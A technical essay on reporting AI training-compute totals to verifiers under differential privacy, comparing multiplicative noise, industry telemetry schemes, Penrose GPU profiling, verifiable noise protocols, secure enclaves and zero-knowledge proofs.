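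The measure is also an average over all the values the reader considers possible. A developer with unusually high utilisation has the most to lose, but its case has little weight in that average because the reader thought it unlikely. Differential privacy and Pufferfish instead set a limit for every protected pair.

### Hiding a value within a factor

The last approach hides a number among others of similar size. *Utility Cost of Formal Privacy for Releasing National Employer-Employee Statistics* (Haney, Machanavajjhala and colleagues, 2017) applied it to data about American employers. Webb and colleagues describe the method as multiplicative Laplace noise, which protects a figure to within a relative error.

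To derive it for a training run, let two totals *x* and *x*′ be neighbours if neither is more than *k* times the other. Taking logarithms turns this ratio into a difference:

|ln *x* − ln *x*′| ≤ ln *k*

The sensitivity of ln *x* is therefore ln *k*, and the Laplace mechanism needs a noise scale of:

*b* = ln(*k*) / ε

The operator adds this noise to ln *x* and converts the result back, which is the same as multiplying *x* by e^noise. The conversion doesn't weaken the guarantee, because anyone with the noisy logarithm could do it.

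| Factor *k* | ε | Half of reports are within a factor of | 95% of reports are within a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.3 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.2 | 2 |

With *k* = 2 and ε = 1, one report in twenty would be wrong by more than a factor of eight, enough to put many runs on the wrong side of a threshold. A logarithmic bin spanning a factor of two is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. The noise adds more error but protects totals at every value, whereas binning makes two totals on either side of a bin edge easy to tell apart.

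The report is too high as often as it is too low, but the errors are larger when it is too high. At *k* = 2 and ε = 1, the average report is 1.9 times the true total, so a verifier who adds up reports from several runs will, on average, overestimate their sum. The verifier can correct this by multiplying each report by 1 − *b*², if the operator discloses the noise scale *b* and it is below 1.

Multiplicative noise suits utilisation because utilisation is proportional to the total. If a competitor knows the chip-hours exactly, two utilisations within a factor of *k* correspond to two totals within a factor of *k*, so the guarantee covers the totals too. The protection weakens gradually for values further apart, with a guarantee of 2ε for two totals that differ by a factor of *k*².

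The operator doesn't need to describe the reader's beliefs. Kifer and Machanavajjhala show that a definition based on neighbours corresponds to assuming a reader who has ruled out every possible dataset except two. Such a reader could know everything else about the run and still have trouble deciding between two neighbouring totals.

Webb and colleagues object to giving every employer the same relative protection. A margin of 10 per cent hides nothing about an ice-cream shop with three employees, because it only spans 2.7 to 3.3 people. At Disneyland Resort the same margin covers thousands of people, although the company itself publishes a figure probably rounded to the nearest thousand. They prefer to define neighbours by the square root of the value, so that larger employers get a margin that is wider in absolute terms but narrower relative to their size.

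Their argument doesn't carry over to training runs. If the square-root rule gave a run of 10^24 operations a margin of 30 per cent, a run of 10^26 would get only about 3 per cent. If the larger run's utilisation were 35 per cent, a competitor who knew its chip-hours could place that figure between roughly 34 and 36 per cent. Competitors most want to know the efficiency of the largest runs, so those runs need at least as wide a relative margin as small ones.

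### When the description of the secret is wrong

All these definitions require someone to identify the secret in advance, and most also require a description of what readers know. Kifer and Machanavajjhala acknowledge that a poor description weakens the guarantee, for instance if the publisher considers only one prior belief or leaves out a reasonable one.

An operator might release an exact total because it considered only readers who don't know its chip-hours. If an outsider later estimates the chip-hours from the site's electricity supply, they can use the total to work out utilisation about as precisely as they estimated the chip-hours, and the operator can't take the total back. The operator could also choose the wrong secret to protect, since protecting utilisation does nothing to protect its algorithmic efficiency.

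Kifer and Machanavajjhala reply that every useful definition rests on assumptions, and that they at least state theirs openly. Ordinary differential privacy also rests on assumptions, though they are less obvious. The choice of neighbours determines what it protects, and its limit on what readers can infer depends on the records being independent. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers ordinary differential privacy for a training log, but it doesn't help an operator decide which readers to plan for.

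Kifer and Machanavajjhala also propose *hedging privacy*, which guards against a mistaken prior. The publisher supplies the distribution it considers most accurate. The guarantee then covers readers with almost any other belief, as long as they give the publisher's distribution a small weight, such as 0.1 per cent. When the data look as the publisher expected, the mechanism can sometimes release an exact count. Otherwise it adds the usual noise. They present their mechanisms as a proof of concept for counting people's records, so the mechanisms would need adapting for one company's total.

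Zhang and colleagues calculate how much a wrong model weakens the guarantee. If the true probabilities differ from the assumed ones by a factor of at most e^*λ*, apart from rare exceptions, ε rises to ε + 2*λ*. With ε = 1 and *λ* = 0.25, a reader who started with even odds could become about 82 per cent sure instead of 73 per cent. This is reassuring if the shape of the operator's assumed distribution is slightly wrong. But a reader who learns the chip-hours can rule out totals to which the operator's model gave high probability, and no small value of *λ* covers that error.

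*Blowfish Privacy* (He, Machanavajjhala and Ding, 2014) replaces the probability distributions with a policy that lists the secrets and the facts about the data that readers may already know. An operator could state, for example, that readers may know its chip-hours to within 10 per cent. Two governments would probably find such a list easier to negotiate than a set of probability distributions. An incomplete list would still leave a gap in the protection. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025), which considers similar definitions for online advertising, notes that the right choice of secret depends on the use.

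For a single total, multiplicative noise is the simplest to specify, because the operator and verifier only have to agree on *k* and ε. Webb and colleagues suggest choosing the margin so that a competitor can't learn more from published figures than it could through its own research. If outsiders can already estimate a run's total to within a factor of two, the operator gains little by choosing a *k* much larger than that. The right *k* would shrink as outside estimates improved, so the two sides would have to review it periodically.

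## Methods from operating-system telemetry applied to a cluster

Once the operator and the verifier have agreed on *k* and ε, they still have to decide whether the operator adds noise to every chip's readings, to each day's total or only to the final figure. Google, Apple and Microsoft have all collected usage data with *local* differential privacy, which adds noise on each device before any data leaves it. This works because a very large number of people use the same product. A training cluster also has many devices, but the secret to be protected is the same for all of them.

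### Randomised response and stored answers

The basic method comes from surveys of the 1960s. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) explains it with the question of whether someone belongs to the Communist Party. The respondent secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer yes for heads or no for tails. On average, three-quarters of the answers are true, but any single yes may have come from the second coin.

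The pollster can still estimate the share of people who are members. The share of yes answers would be a quarter if nobody were a member and three-quarters if everyone were. If *Y* is the share of yes answers, the share of members is about 2(*Y* − 0.25), so 30 per cent yes answers would mean that about 10 per cent are members. A member is three times as likely as a non-member to answer yes, which makes ε the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

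This protection disappears if the pollster keeps asking the same person. Suppose a respondent flips new coins each time and answers yes 75 times out of 100. If the pollster started with even odds that this person was a member, the chance that they are not is about 1 in 7 × 10^23.

In general, if each of *T* independent reports has a guarantee of ε, the combined guarantee can be as weak as *T*ε, because each report can multiply the odds between two possibilities by e^ε and these factors multiply together. Microsoft Research's *Collecting telemetry data privately* gives the example of 100 reports. At ε = 1 each, they could multiply the odds by e^100, or about 10^43, which makes the combined guarantee worthless.

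RAPPOR, which Google built for its Chrome browser, avoids this by flipping the coins only once. The browser stores the noisy answer and uses it in place of the true one from then on. Someone who collects a thousand reports can work out the stored answer but learns nothing more about the true one. A fixed set of answers could also identify the device, so RAPPOR adds fresh noise to every report as well. It converts text, such as the address of a home page, into a row of bits and treats each bit as the answer to a yes-or-no question. By 2014 Google had used RAPPOR on a limited scale, with data from Chrome users who had agreed to share statistics, to study software that hijacks browser settings.

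Erlingsson and colleagues also tested RAPPOR on the names of programs running on 10,133 Windows computers. A single report had an ε of about 1.07. By their formula, the stored answer for any one name had an ε of 4.4, which limits how much a collector could learn from any number of reports about that name.

Local noise requires a large number of reports. The test identified only ten program names, each of which made up at least 2.5 per cent of the reports. At ε = 1.1, even the simplest version of the method needs about a million reports to detect an answer that 1 per cent of people give, and 100 million to detect one that 0.1 per cent give.

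Stored answers also protect a value only while it stays the same. Erlingsson and colleagues give the extreme example of someone reporting their age in days, which changes every day, so stored answers provide no lasting protection. A training run's total number of operations changes in the same way, but faster.

### Apple's daily limits

Apple reduces the privacy loss from repeated reports by limiting how many each device sends. *Learning with Privacy at Scale* explains how Apple counts emoji. The device picks one of 65,536 hash functions at random and uses it to assign the emoji to one of 1,024 positions. It writes a row of 1,024 bits with a 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else, then flips each bit with a probability of about 12 per cent, which gives the row an ε of 4. Once a day, the device sends a random sample of its rows, up to a fixed limit and without any device identifier. Apple's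 server adds up the rows from all devices and corrects for the flips.

A daily limit slows the loss of privacy but doesn't stop it. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang, Korolova and colleagues, 2017) analysed the code on Macs and found that each item had an ε of 1 or 2, but that the four uses Apple had first announced could together reach an ε of 16 a day. This limit reset every day, so the total could reach 480 after 30 days.

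Apple also deletes IP addresses and any link between records, which makes it hard to collect one person's reports and average them. This protection depends on Apple following its own rules. It wouldn't help a cluster operator, because the verifier has to know which cluster a report came from.

In 2025 Apple described a newer use of on-device noise, which is to find popular requests to its custom emoji generator. Apple asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a given piece of text, and the devices sometimes answer at random. Apple sets the noise so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people have used it. This protects people who type something unusual, but a verifier is looking for unusual events, because very few training runs reach 10^26 operations.

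### Microsoft's one-bit reports

App usage is harder to protect than a browser setting because it changes a little every day. Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin (2017), in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately*, describe Microsoft's solution, which the company introduced in a 2017 update to Windows 10. Every six hours, Windows reports how long the user spent in an app, and the report is a single bit. If the user spent *x* seconds in the app out of a possible *m*, the computer sends a 1 with this probability, and otherwise sends a 0:

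1/(e^ε + 1) + (*x*/*m*) × (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1, the computer sends a 1 with a probability of 27 per cent if the user never opened the app, 38 per cent if they used it for 90 minutes and 73 per cent if they used it for the whole six hours. The highest probability is e times the lowest, which is the largest ratio the guarantee allows.

Microsoft then estimates the average usage from the bits *b* of all *n* computers:

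estimated mean = (*m*/*n*) × the sum of [*b*(e^ε + 1) − 1] / (e^ε − 1)

At ε = 1, this formula counts each 1 as 1.58 times *m* and each 0 as −0.58 times *m*. Neither value is possible for one computer, because usage must be between 0 and *m*. With *m* at six hours, for example, a 1 counts as about nine and a half hours. But the errors cancel in a large group. If everyone used the app for 90 minutes, about 38.4 per cent of the bits would be 1s, and the estimate would be 90 minutes.

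The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of computers. In this example, the typical error is about 23 seconds with a million computers and nearly 4 minutes with 10,000. With one computer it is more than six hours, so the estimate is useless.

The next step is to round the usage, so that small daily changes don't require a new answer. Each computer draws a random offset once, keeps it, and uses it in rounding. With the widest possible range, the computer rounds every value to either zero or six hours. Ding and colleagues chose random offsets over rounding every value to the middle of a fixed range because, if most people's usage fell near the bottom of a range, most of the errors would be in the same direction.

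A computer with an offset of 200 minutes adds 200 to the true usage. It rounds the usage up to six hours if the sum is at least 360 minutes, and down to zero otherwise. It therefore rounds up whenever the user spends at least 160 minutes in the app. Other computers have different offsets. Among computers whose users spend 90 minutes in the app, a quarter round up and the rest round down, so their rounded values still average 90 minutes. Ding and colleagues prove that this rounding doesn't increase the error of the estimate.

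Finally, the computer uses the first formula to draw one random bit for zero and another for six hours. It stores both and from then on sends whichever bit matches the rounded value. If a user spent between 60 and 120 minutes in the app every time, the computer would send the same stored bit for years, and Microsoft would learn nothing new from the later reports.

If the bit changes, though, Microsoft can tell that the user's habits have changed. Windows therefore flips each outgoing bit with 20 per cent probability, so that a single change could be due to chance. This makes the possible error in the average about two-thirds larger.

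The resulting guarantee is weaker than ordinary differential privacy, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. It makes users hard to tell apart only if they have the same pattern of changes over time. In 31 days of data from 3 million people, more than 2 million never changed their rounded value for a given app. But between 1 and 5 per cent of users had a pattern that at most one other person shared. A cluster whose chips fail, restart and move between jobs would probably resemble those users more than the majority.

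Microsoft's scheme can handle a value that only rises, such as age in days, but it reveals very little about that value. The rounded value changes once, when the true value passes a secret point that depends on the offset. If a cluster reported its running total of operations this way, the verifier would see the reported bit change at most once, and would learn from the change only that the total had passed some unknown number. This would protect the operator's secrets but wouldn't let the verifier check whether the total had crossed a given threshold.

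### Adding noise after the sum

Some newer systems no longer add noise on the device because it makes the results much less accurate. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison in explaining Google's current approach. With local noise, each device has to hide its own value, so a million computers add a million separate errors. If a trusted party first adds up the true values, adding one random number to the total is enough to hide any one of them. In the app example, at ε = 1, the typical error in the average would be about 0.03 seconds with this method, instead of 23 seconds with local noise.

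It is hard to find a party that everyone trusts with the true values. Google uses secure hardware in that role. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how this works for Recorder, a voice-recording app on Google's Pixel phones. The phone encrypts a transcript and sends it to a protected part of a server, which Google's staff can't inspect. There, a language model sorts the transcripts by topic, and a program counts the transcripts in each topic and adds noise to the counts. In the published example, the privacy guarantee for each user is ε = 1.

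The system also limits how many times an analyst can use each upload. Cheu and colleagues explain that the service holding the decryption keys records which uploads have contributed to earlier results. Once an upload reaches its limit, the analyst can't use it again, so nobody can run the same count a hundred times and average away the noise.

In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) add a second layer of protection in case someone breaks into the secure hardware. Phones encrypt their data so that Google's server can add it up without decrypting it. The server can decrypt only the sum, which already includes noise. Google's first use of this method is to measure how well Android's on-device safety features work.

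Microsoft has also published statistics with noise added only after collection. *PETs Use Case* (Future of Privacy Forum, April 2026) describes a project that used Windows telemetry to estimate digital literacy across the United States. Researchers collected data from October 2022 to March 2023, scored each computer by the apps it ran, and combined the scores by ZIP code. The total ε was 4.1. Because they planned to release one fixed dataset, the researchers could decide in advance how to divide that total among the calculations.

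### Thousands of chips doing one job

All these systems are meant to let a company learn an average while hiding each user's value, but in a training run the average itself is the information that needs to be hidden.

Suppose each chip in a cluster of 16,384 used Microsoft's one-bit method to report its utilisation, at ε = 1 per chip. A single bit would reveal very little about its chip, and all the bits together would take up only two kilobytes. But if the true average utilisation were 35 per cent, the verifier could estimate it from those bits with a typical error of only 0.8 percentage points. Storing and reusing the bits would stop the estimate from improving over time, but the first round of reports would already have revealed the cluster's average utilisation to within that error.

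When an operator adds independent noise to every row of a training log, the errors partly cancel in the average. Averaging 16,384 readings divides the typical error by 128, the square root of 16,384. If the noise in each chip's utilisation were typically 20 percentage points, the average would typically be off by about 0.16 points.

The operator could compensate by adding more noise to each chip's reading, but making the cluster's total uncertain by 30 per cent would require noise about 38 times as large as the chip's true reading. Many chips would then appear to have done a large negative number of operations. The total would be no better protected than if the operator had summed the true readings and changed the result by 30 per cent.

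Cheu and colleagues mention a compromise from other systems, in which each device adds a small share of noise and the shares add up to a single draw of the right size. A cluster could use this if no single machine should hold the exact total. The size of each share would still depend on the noise needed in the total. If the operator's software or a secure meter already holds the total, it is simpler to add the noise there.

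### Why one draw is enough

The operator also has to decide how often to draw new noise. If it reports the cluster's average speed every day and multiplies it by a new random factor each time, a verifier could average 30 days of reports and reduce the error by a factor of about 5.5. In differential privacy, 30 reports at ε = 1 could have a combined ε of up to 30. The same problem arises if the operator draws separate noise for two regulators who then compare their figures.

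Reusing the noise is safer, but if the operator adds the same secret number to every running total, the number cancels when the verifier subtracts one report from another. The difference between the totals on day 10 and day 20 would then be exactly the number of operations the cluster completed in those ten days. The verifier could divide this by the chip-seconds to calculate utilisation.

There is a better method for publishing a running total, often called the tree method. Ding and colleagues credit it to two groups that published it in 2010, one led by Cynthia Dwork and the other made up of Hubert Chan, Elaine Shi and Dawn Song. The operator divides the run into blocks of 1 hour, 2 hours, 4 hours and so on, and adds noise once to the total for each block. To report the running total after 13 hours, the operator adds the noisy totals for an 8-hour, a 4-hour and a 1-hour block.

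Each running total uses at most one block of each size, so it contains only a few errors. But every hour belongs to one block of each size. A 30-day run has 720 hours and needs ten block sizes, up to 512 hours, so a job that ran during one hour could affect ten block totals. Each total then needs ten times as much noise to keep the overall ε the same.

It can be compared with two simpler methods. In the first, the operator adds fresh noise to every running total. A job would appear in all the later totals, so the operator would have to divide ε among all the reports. In the second, the operator adds noise to the work done in each period and then sums the noisy figures. A job would affect only one period's figure, but the errors would build up in the running total.

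The table gives the typical error (the standard deviation) in the running total, as a multiple of the size of the job the operator wants to hide. The values apply when the job fits within one reporting period and ε = 1 for the whole 30 days.

| Reporting interval | Number of reports | Fresh noise on every total | Noise on each period, at the end | Tree method, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 720 | 1,000 | 38 | 42 |
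| 1 minute | 43,200 | 61,000 | 290 | 88 |
| 1 second | 2.6 million | 3.7 million | 2,300 | 140 |

The tree method's error grows roughly as the 1.5 power of the logarithm of the number of reports. Going from hourly reports to one every second multiplies the number of reports by 3,600 but the error by only about 3.4. But with hourly reports, the tree is no better than adding noise to each report.

Its low error also depends on the secret being small. A job that lasts an hour might be a few thousandths of the run, so an error 42 times that size could be acceptable. If the secret is utilisation, which affects every hour, the unit in the table becomes the amount by which a change in utilisation changes the final total.

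To hide whether DeepSeek-V3 ran at 30 or 40 per cent utilisation, the noise has to cover a difference of 9.5 × 10^23 operations. With hourly tree reports, a 30-day run of the same size could have a typical error of 4 × 10^25 operations, 12 times the run's true total. Adding noise once, to the final total, would make the error about 30 times smaller.

To protect utilisation, the operator should therefore draw the noise once, apply it to the run's total and report the result after the run ends. The operator should answer any repeat query with that same result.

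If a rule requires progress reports, the operator could draw one random factor at the start and multiply every running total by it. Subtracting one report from another wouldn't remove the factor, so the verifier would be as uncertain about the cluster's speed as about its total operations. The verifier would still see when the run paused and what share of the work was done each week. It could also recover the factor if it learned the true number of operations for any part of the run, for instance from a test job of known size.

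### Penrose

Penrose is the closest existing design to product telemetry for AI chips. McDougall, Davies and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and NVIDIA published it in September 2025 in *Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs*. It would show chip makers how volunteering customers use their GPUs. Chip makers can study public models in their own laboratories, but they know little about how companies such as OpenAI run private ones.

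NVIDIA's detailed profiling tools can make a program take two to ten times as long if they measure every kernel. To avoid slowing customers' programs, Penrose measures only one kernel in 10,000, and changes its starting point every ten minutes so that it doesn't keep measuring the same ones. In tests of 154 AI programs on a real A100, sampling at this rate slowed them by 0.045 per cent on average and 7 per cent at most. Measuring one kernel in 1,000 slowed them by 7.55 per cent on average.

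The GPU has no record of the name of the program it is running, so Penrose identifies programs by the order in which they call kernels. It reduces a sequence of up to 10,000 kernel names to 100 numbers using hash functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. If two sets of numbers are similar enough, a central server treats them as coming from the same program. In tests, this method matched about 95 per cent of sequences correctly.

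The software on each GPU then sorts its measurements into a histogram with 128 bins. For memory traffic, for example, each bin counts the kernels whose traffic fell within a certain range. The software sends a histogram after 10,000 measurements. The kernels in the tests lasted 30 microseconds on average, so this would take about 50 minutes.

Two organisations handle the histograms. The first runs the central server, which receives them encrypted through Tor, a network that hides the sender's internet address. Penrose uses Paillier encryption, in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted sum of the originals, so the server can add up the histograms for each program without reading any of them. The second organisation, the chip maker, holds the only decryption key and receives only the sums. This protects customers only if the two organisations follow the rules and don't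 share data with each other.

McDougall and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how quickly Penrose would measure all the kernels in a large number of programs. In the simulation, 100,000 GPUs ran 2,000 different programs, and Penrose measured at least 99 per cent of the kernels in nearly every program within a day. The simulation matched the results of running Penrose on 32 real A100s. Sampling introduced little error. Only 1.4 per cent of the histogram bins for memory traffic differed by more than 5 per cent from complete measurements.

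They considered differential privacy and rejected it. Nobody knows in advance what the counters will look like across so many programs, so it is hard to judge how much noise the histograms can tolerate. They report that noise made the data less useful in their experiments, but give no figures. They also thought differential privacy was unnecessary, because Tor already separates each histogram from its sender and the data contains no other details that someone could match with outside records.

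That reasoning depends on many customers running the same program. If 1,000 customers use a popular image generator, the sum of their histograms reveals little about any one of them. Encryption hides the individual histograms but doesn't limit what the sum reveals, so if only one customer runs a program, the sum is that customer's histogram.

A frontier training run would almost certainly be in that position, because its developer writes much of the software itself and nobody else runs the same model. McDougall and colleagues accept that only one user is likely to run a given private program, and that the server's data will show how often it runs. They argue that this doesn't identify the user. But if one program sent 33 histograms a second, and its kernels were as short as those in the tests, it would have to be running on about 100,000 GPUs. Few companies have that many, so the chip maker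 could probably guess which company was running it.

The chip maker could also estimate the run's utilisation, because tensor activity is one of the counters Penrose can collect. It could work out roughly how many chips were running, and for how long, from the number of histograms.

Sampling wouldn't hide much either. McDougall and colleagues warn that their method would struggle if every customer ran different programs, because each program would produce too few measurements. But if 100,000 chips in a large training run all ran the same sequence of kernels, and each measured one kernel in 10,000 from a random starting point, about ten chips would measure any given kernel.

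Penrose's encrypted addition could still be useful to a verifier. Each chip could encrypt its count of operations, and the verifier would see only the cluster's total. This would take little computing, since one ordinary server could add 8,075 histograms a second, about 240 times as many as 100,000 GPUs would send. But the operator would need to add noise to the total before the verifier decrypted it.

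## Who adds the noise, and yes-or-no answers as an alternative

An AI developer near a legal threshold could gain a lot by choosing the random factor in its reported total, unlike Windows users, who gain nothing by choosing which random bit their computers send to Microsoft.

Suppose a run used 1.3 × 10^26 operations, and the operator reports the total with multiplicative noise at *k* = 2 and ε = 1. An honest draw would put the reported figure below 10^26 about 34 per cent of the time, so a report of 9 × 10^25 would not look suspicious. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, warn that the noise gives a dishonest publisher "a perfect alibi". The operator could even get a figure below 10^26 without inventing one, by rerunning the correct software about three times on average. The verifier can't ask to see the noise, because anyone who knows the noise can work out the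 true total.

Letting the verifier draw the noise is no better. If the verifier adds the noise itself, it sees the exact total first. If it sends the operator a random factor to multiply the total by, it can divide the report by that factor to recover the exact total. If the operator draws the noise, the verifier can't check for bias over many reports, because a developer finishes few runs of this size and the verifier doesn't know their true totals.

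### Cheating with noise on each chip

If every chip adds its own noise, a few dishonest chips can do more damage than they could without noise. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, studied an attacker who controls *m* of the *n* devices in a survey. An attacker who only lies about those devices' data can shift the average of yes-or-no answers by about *m*/*n*, but one who skips the randomisation and chooses the messages directly can shift it by about *m*/(ε*n*), which is ten times as much at ε = 0.1.

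The extra influence comes from the correction for noise. A noisy bit depends only weakly on the true answer, so the collector has to scale up every bit, including the false ones, to recover the average. Cheu, Smith and Ullman prove that no protocol can avoid this if each device reports once without further exchanges.

At ε = 0.1, Microsoft's one-bit formula counts each 0 as about −950 per cent of the maximum. If a cluster's true average utilisation is 35 per cent and 1 per cent of its chips always send a 0, the estimate falls by about 10 percentage points. If 4 per cent of the chips always sent a 0, the estimate would fall below zero. If the same 1 per cent of chips instead reported zero utilisation but randomised that value correctly, the estimate would fall by only 0.35 points.

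An operator that controls every chip doesn't need such a subtle attack, but the result matters to a verifier who has good reason to trust most of the chips and worries about the rest. Cheu, Smith and Ullman recommend forcing devices to randomise correctly or using cryptography to add the noise after summing.

### Randomness from both sides

Two parties who distrust each other can still toss a fair coin remotely. Each picks a random number and sends the other a *commitment*, a coded version that hides the number but prevents the sender from changing it later. They then reveal both numbers and add them. The result is random if at least one of them chose honestly. However, both sides know the result, so using it directly as noise would hide nothing from the verifier.

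Biswas and Cormode solve this by combining public coins with secret ones:

1. The operator picks a secret bit, 0 or 1, and sends the verifier a commitment to it.
2. The two sides toss a public coin.
3. If the coin shows 1, the operator flips its secret bit. If it shows 0, the operator keeps the bit as it is.
4. They repeat this many times, and the operator adds the sum of the final bits to the true figure as noise.

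The operator chose each bit before seeing the coin, so it can't steer the noise, and the verifier can't remove the noise because it never sees the bits. The verifier can still check the arithmetic, because anyone can combine commitments to several numbers into a commitment to their sum. The operator also proves that every committed bit is a 0 or a 1, using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

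Their formula requires about 2,400 coin tosses for a simple count at ε = 1, if both sides accept a one in ten billion chance that the guarantee fails. The number of tosses grows with 1/ε², so ε = 0.001 would take about 2.4 billion. Sun and He (2025), in *VDDP*, report that the method takes more than 30 minutes at ε = 0.001. Sun and He's version builds Laplace noise one binary digit at a time and produces its proofs 50 times to 4 million times faster, with the largest gains at small ε.

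Speed matters little for a single report at the end of a months-long run. The slower method also protects the operator from a verifier who breaks the protocol, so it may suit a treaty better. Sun and He assume that the verifier follows the protocol but may try to learn what it can from the messages.

Both methods are for counts. To use multiplicative noise, the operator could express its total as a number of 1 per cent steps (a factor of two is about 70 steps) and add noise to that number. It would then have to prove that it had converted the total correctly.

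*Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling* (2022) calculates noise from the respondent's secret number and the verifier's challenge, again with a proof. This would help with the problem of repeated draws, because rerunning the software produces the same noise if the operator committed to its secret before seeing the challenge.

Biswas and Cormode prove that no method of this kind can be secure if both sides have unlimited computing power. A more practical weakness is that the methods' proofs show that the noise and the addition are correct, but not that the input figures are true. If the operator alone holds the data, it can start from a false total and add the noise correctly.

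### What protected hardware needs

A secure enclave, also called a *trusted execution environment*, could collect the chips' readings, sum them, add random noise and release only the noisy total, much as Google's protected servers do with data from phones. When the enclave starts, its hardware calculates a hash (a short fingerprint) of the loaded software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The verifier can check this signed report, called an *attestation*, to confirm which program is running.

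The program's answer is reliable only if the readings it receives are. Today's GPUs provide little trustworthy telemetry, and a capable owner can modify them or imitate them in software, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers existing performance counters the weakest basis for metering against a determined adversary, because they were designed for debugging. One stronger design would put a second processor next to the AI chip, in a tamper-resistant case, to monitor every instruction and all data that enters or leaves the chip.

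Each reading also needs a signature from the chip that produced it and a fresh random number from the verifier, so the operator can't resend an old report. These signatures depend on the manufacturer. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that anyone with access to the manufacturer's keys could in principle sign a valid report for any software without having the chip. A state is unlikely to accept that risk if all the manufacturers are based in a rival country.

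The verifier then has to know that the program behind the hash does what both sides agreed. The verifier needs source code that both sides can inspect, and a way to confirm that the running program came from that code. The hash must also cover every setting that affects the result, such as ε and the number of draws allowed. Otherwise the operator could change a setting without changing the hash. Gloria Z reports that an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system found vulnerabilities caused by this kind of gap.

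Software for drawing noise is more developed than the rest. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) presents SampCert, a library that draws Laplace and Gaussian noise and is supported by more than 12,000 lines of computer-checked proof. Amazon Web Services uses it in its differential privacy product. The operator has as much reason as the verifier to insist on such proofs. Sun and He found in 2026 that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a noise library that destroys its privacy protection while the output still looks normal to everyone else. A verifier who supplied the library could use such a backdoor to learn what the noise was meant to hide.

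Enclaves are also vulnerable to anyone with physical access to the machine, including the operator. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a cheap physical attack that defeated the latest protections from all three chipmakers. Ansari argues that treaty hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable if inspectors can reliably detect tampering, which is also the standard in nuclear inspections.

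A different design builds the noise into the AI chip. In Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues' (2026) *DataGuard*, the chip tags results that have passed through its noise unit, and only tagged data can leave the device. In simulations this slowed training by less than 0.3 per cent. The design is for data owners such as hospitals, which might let an outside company's software train on patient records, so it assumes that the owner is honest. It could therefore protect an AI developer from verifier-supplied software that tries to leak raw readings, but not the verifier from a developer who supplies false readings.

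Even a perfect attestation covers only the program that produced it. Gloria Z warns that the same machine could run a second, unmonitored program beside the approved one. If 1 per cent of a 10,000-GPU data centre were hidden, and each chip completed 10^15 operations a second, the hidden chips would take about 100 days to reach 10^24 operations, the limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The same chips would take more than 30 years to reach 10^26, the threshold in the American state laws, so a small gap matters much less under those laws.

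### Adding up the sites first

A developer can train one model at several sites, so someone has to add up the exact totals before anyone rounds them or adds noise. Suppose five sites each complete 3 × 10^25 operations of a run that totals 1.5 × 10^26. Each site could truthfully report that it was below 10^26. If each site reported only the order of magnitude, the verifier would know only that the total was between 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26.

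If each site adds its own noise, the errors partly cancel in the sum, and the verifier would learn the run's utilisation more precisely than the operator intended. For example, if each report typically has a 30 per cent error, the sum is typically off by only 13 per cent. Each site could instead add enough noise to protect the whole total, as Biswas and Cormode require when some of the parties might leave out their share of the noise. The typical error in the sum would then be 2.2 times what a single draw of noise would cause.

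Cloud companies already record chip-hours and chip types for billing. But Ansari notes that each company's records cover only its own customers' use of its own machines. A customer can split its work between providers or use its own data centre, so a verifier would need signed totals from every provider and data centre involved. Encrypted addition, as in Penrose, could combine the totals without revealing any one site's figure to the party adding them.

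A developer could also declare the stages of a single run as several unrelated runs. Petrie and Aarne (2025) add in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that it could disguise the results of earlier work as ordinary outside data. They propose that chips log a hash of any data that enters the cluster, along with the operation count. A log covering a million sources would be about 30 megabytes.

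A companion report, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues' (2025) *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describes how to add up the computation used to produce a finished model. Each chip would attach a verifiable receipt to every result it passed on, stating how many operations had gone into that result. Someone could trace the receipts from the final weights back to the model's random starting weights and count each operation once. The receipts could also show how the developer had divided the model among its chips, so they would have to stay inside protected hardware.

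### Releasing only yes or no

Once protected hardware holds a trustworthy exact total, the operator may not need to add noise. The hardware could compare the total with the legal threshold and release only a yes-or-no answer. The operator would have no random number to choose, and the verifier could repeat the calculation as often as it liked and get the same result.

A yes-or-no answer reveals almost nothing about a run far from the threshold. A competitor can already tell from DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours that it used fewer than 10^26 operations, so a "no" would add nothing. The answer reveals more about a run near the threshold. A competitor who knew that a run had used 100,000 H100s for 29 days could conclude from a "yes" that 16-bit utilisation was at least 40 per cent. An exact answer doesn't satisfy differential privacy, because two nearly equal totals on either side of the threshold always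 produce different answers.

A zero-knowledge proof could provide the same answer with less reliance on chip manufacturers. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes one for large training runs. Before training, the developer publishes a combined hash of the model's architecture, starting weights and data, and states the maximum number of operations the run will use. During training, the developer's chips publish hashes of intermediate results. Devices on the network cables separately record hashes of the traffic between machines.

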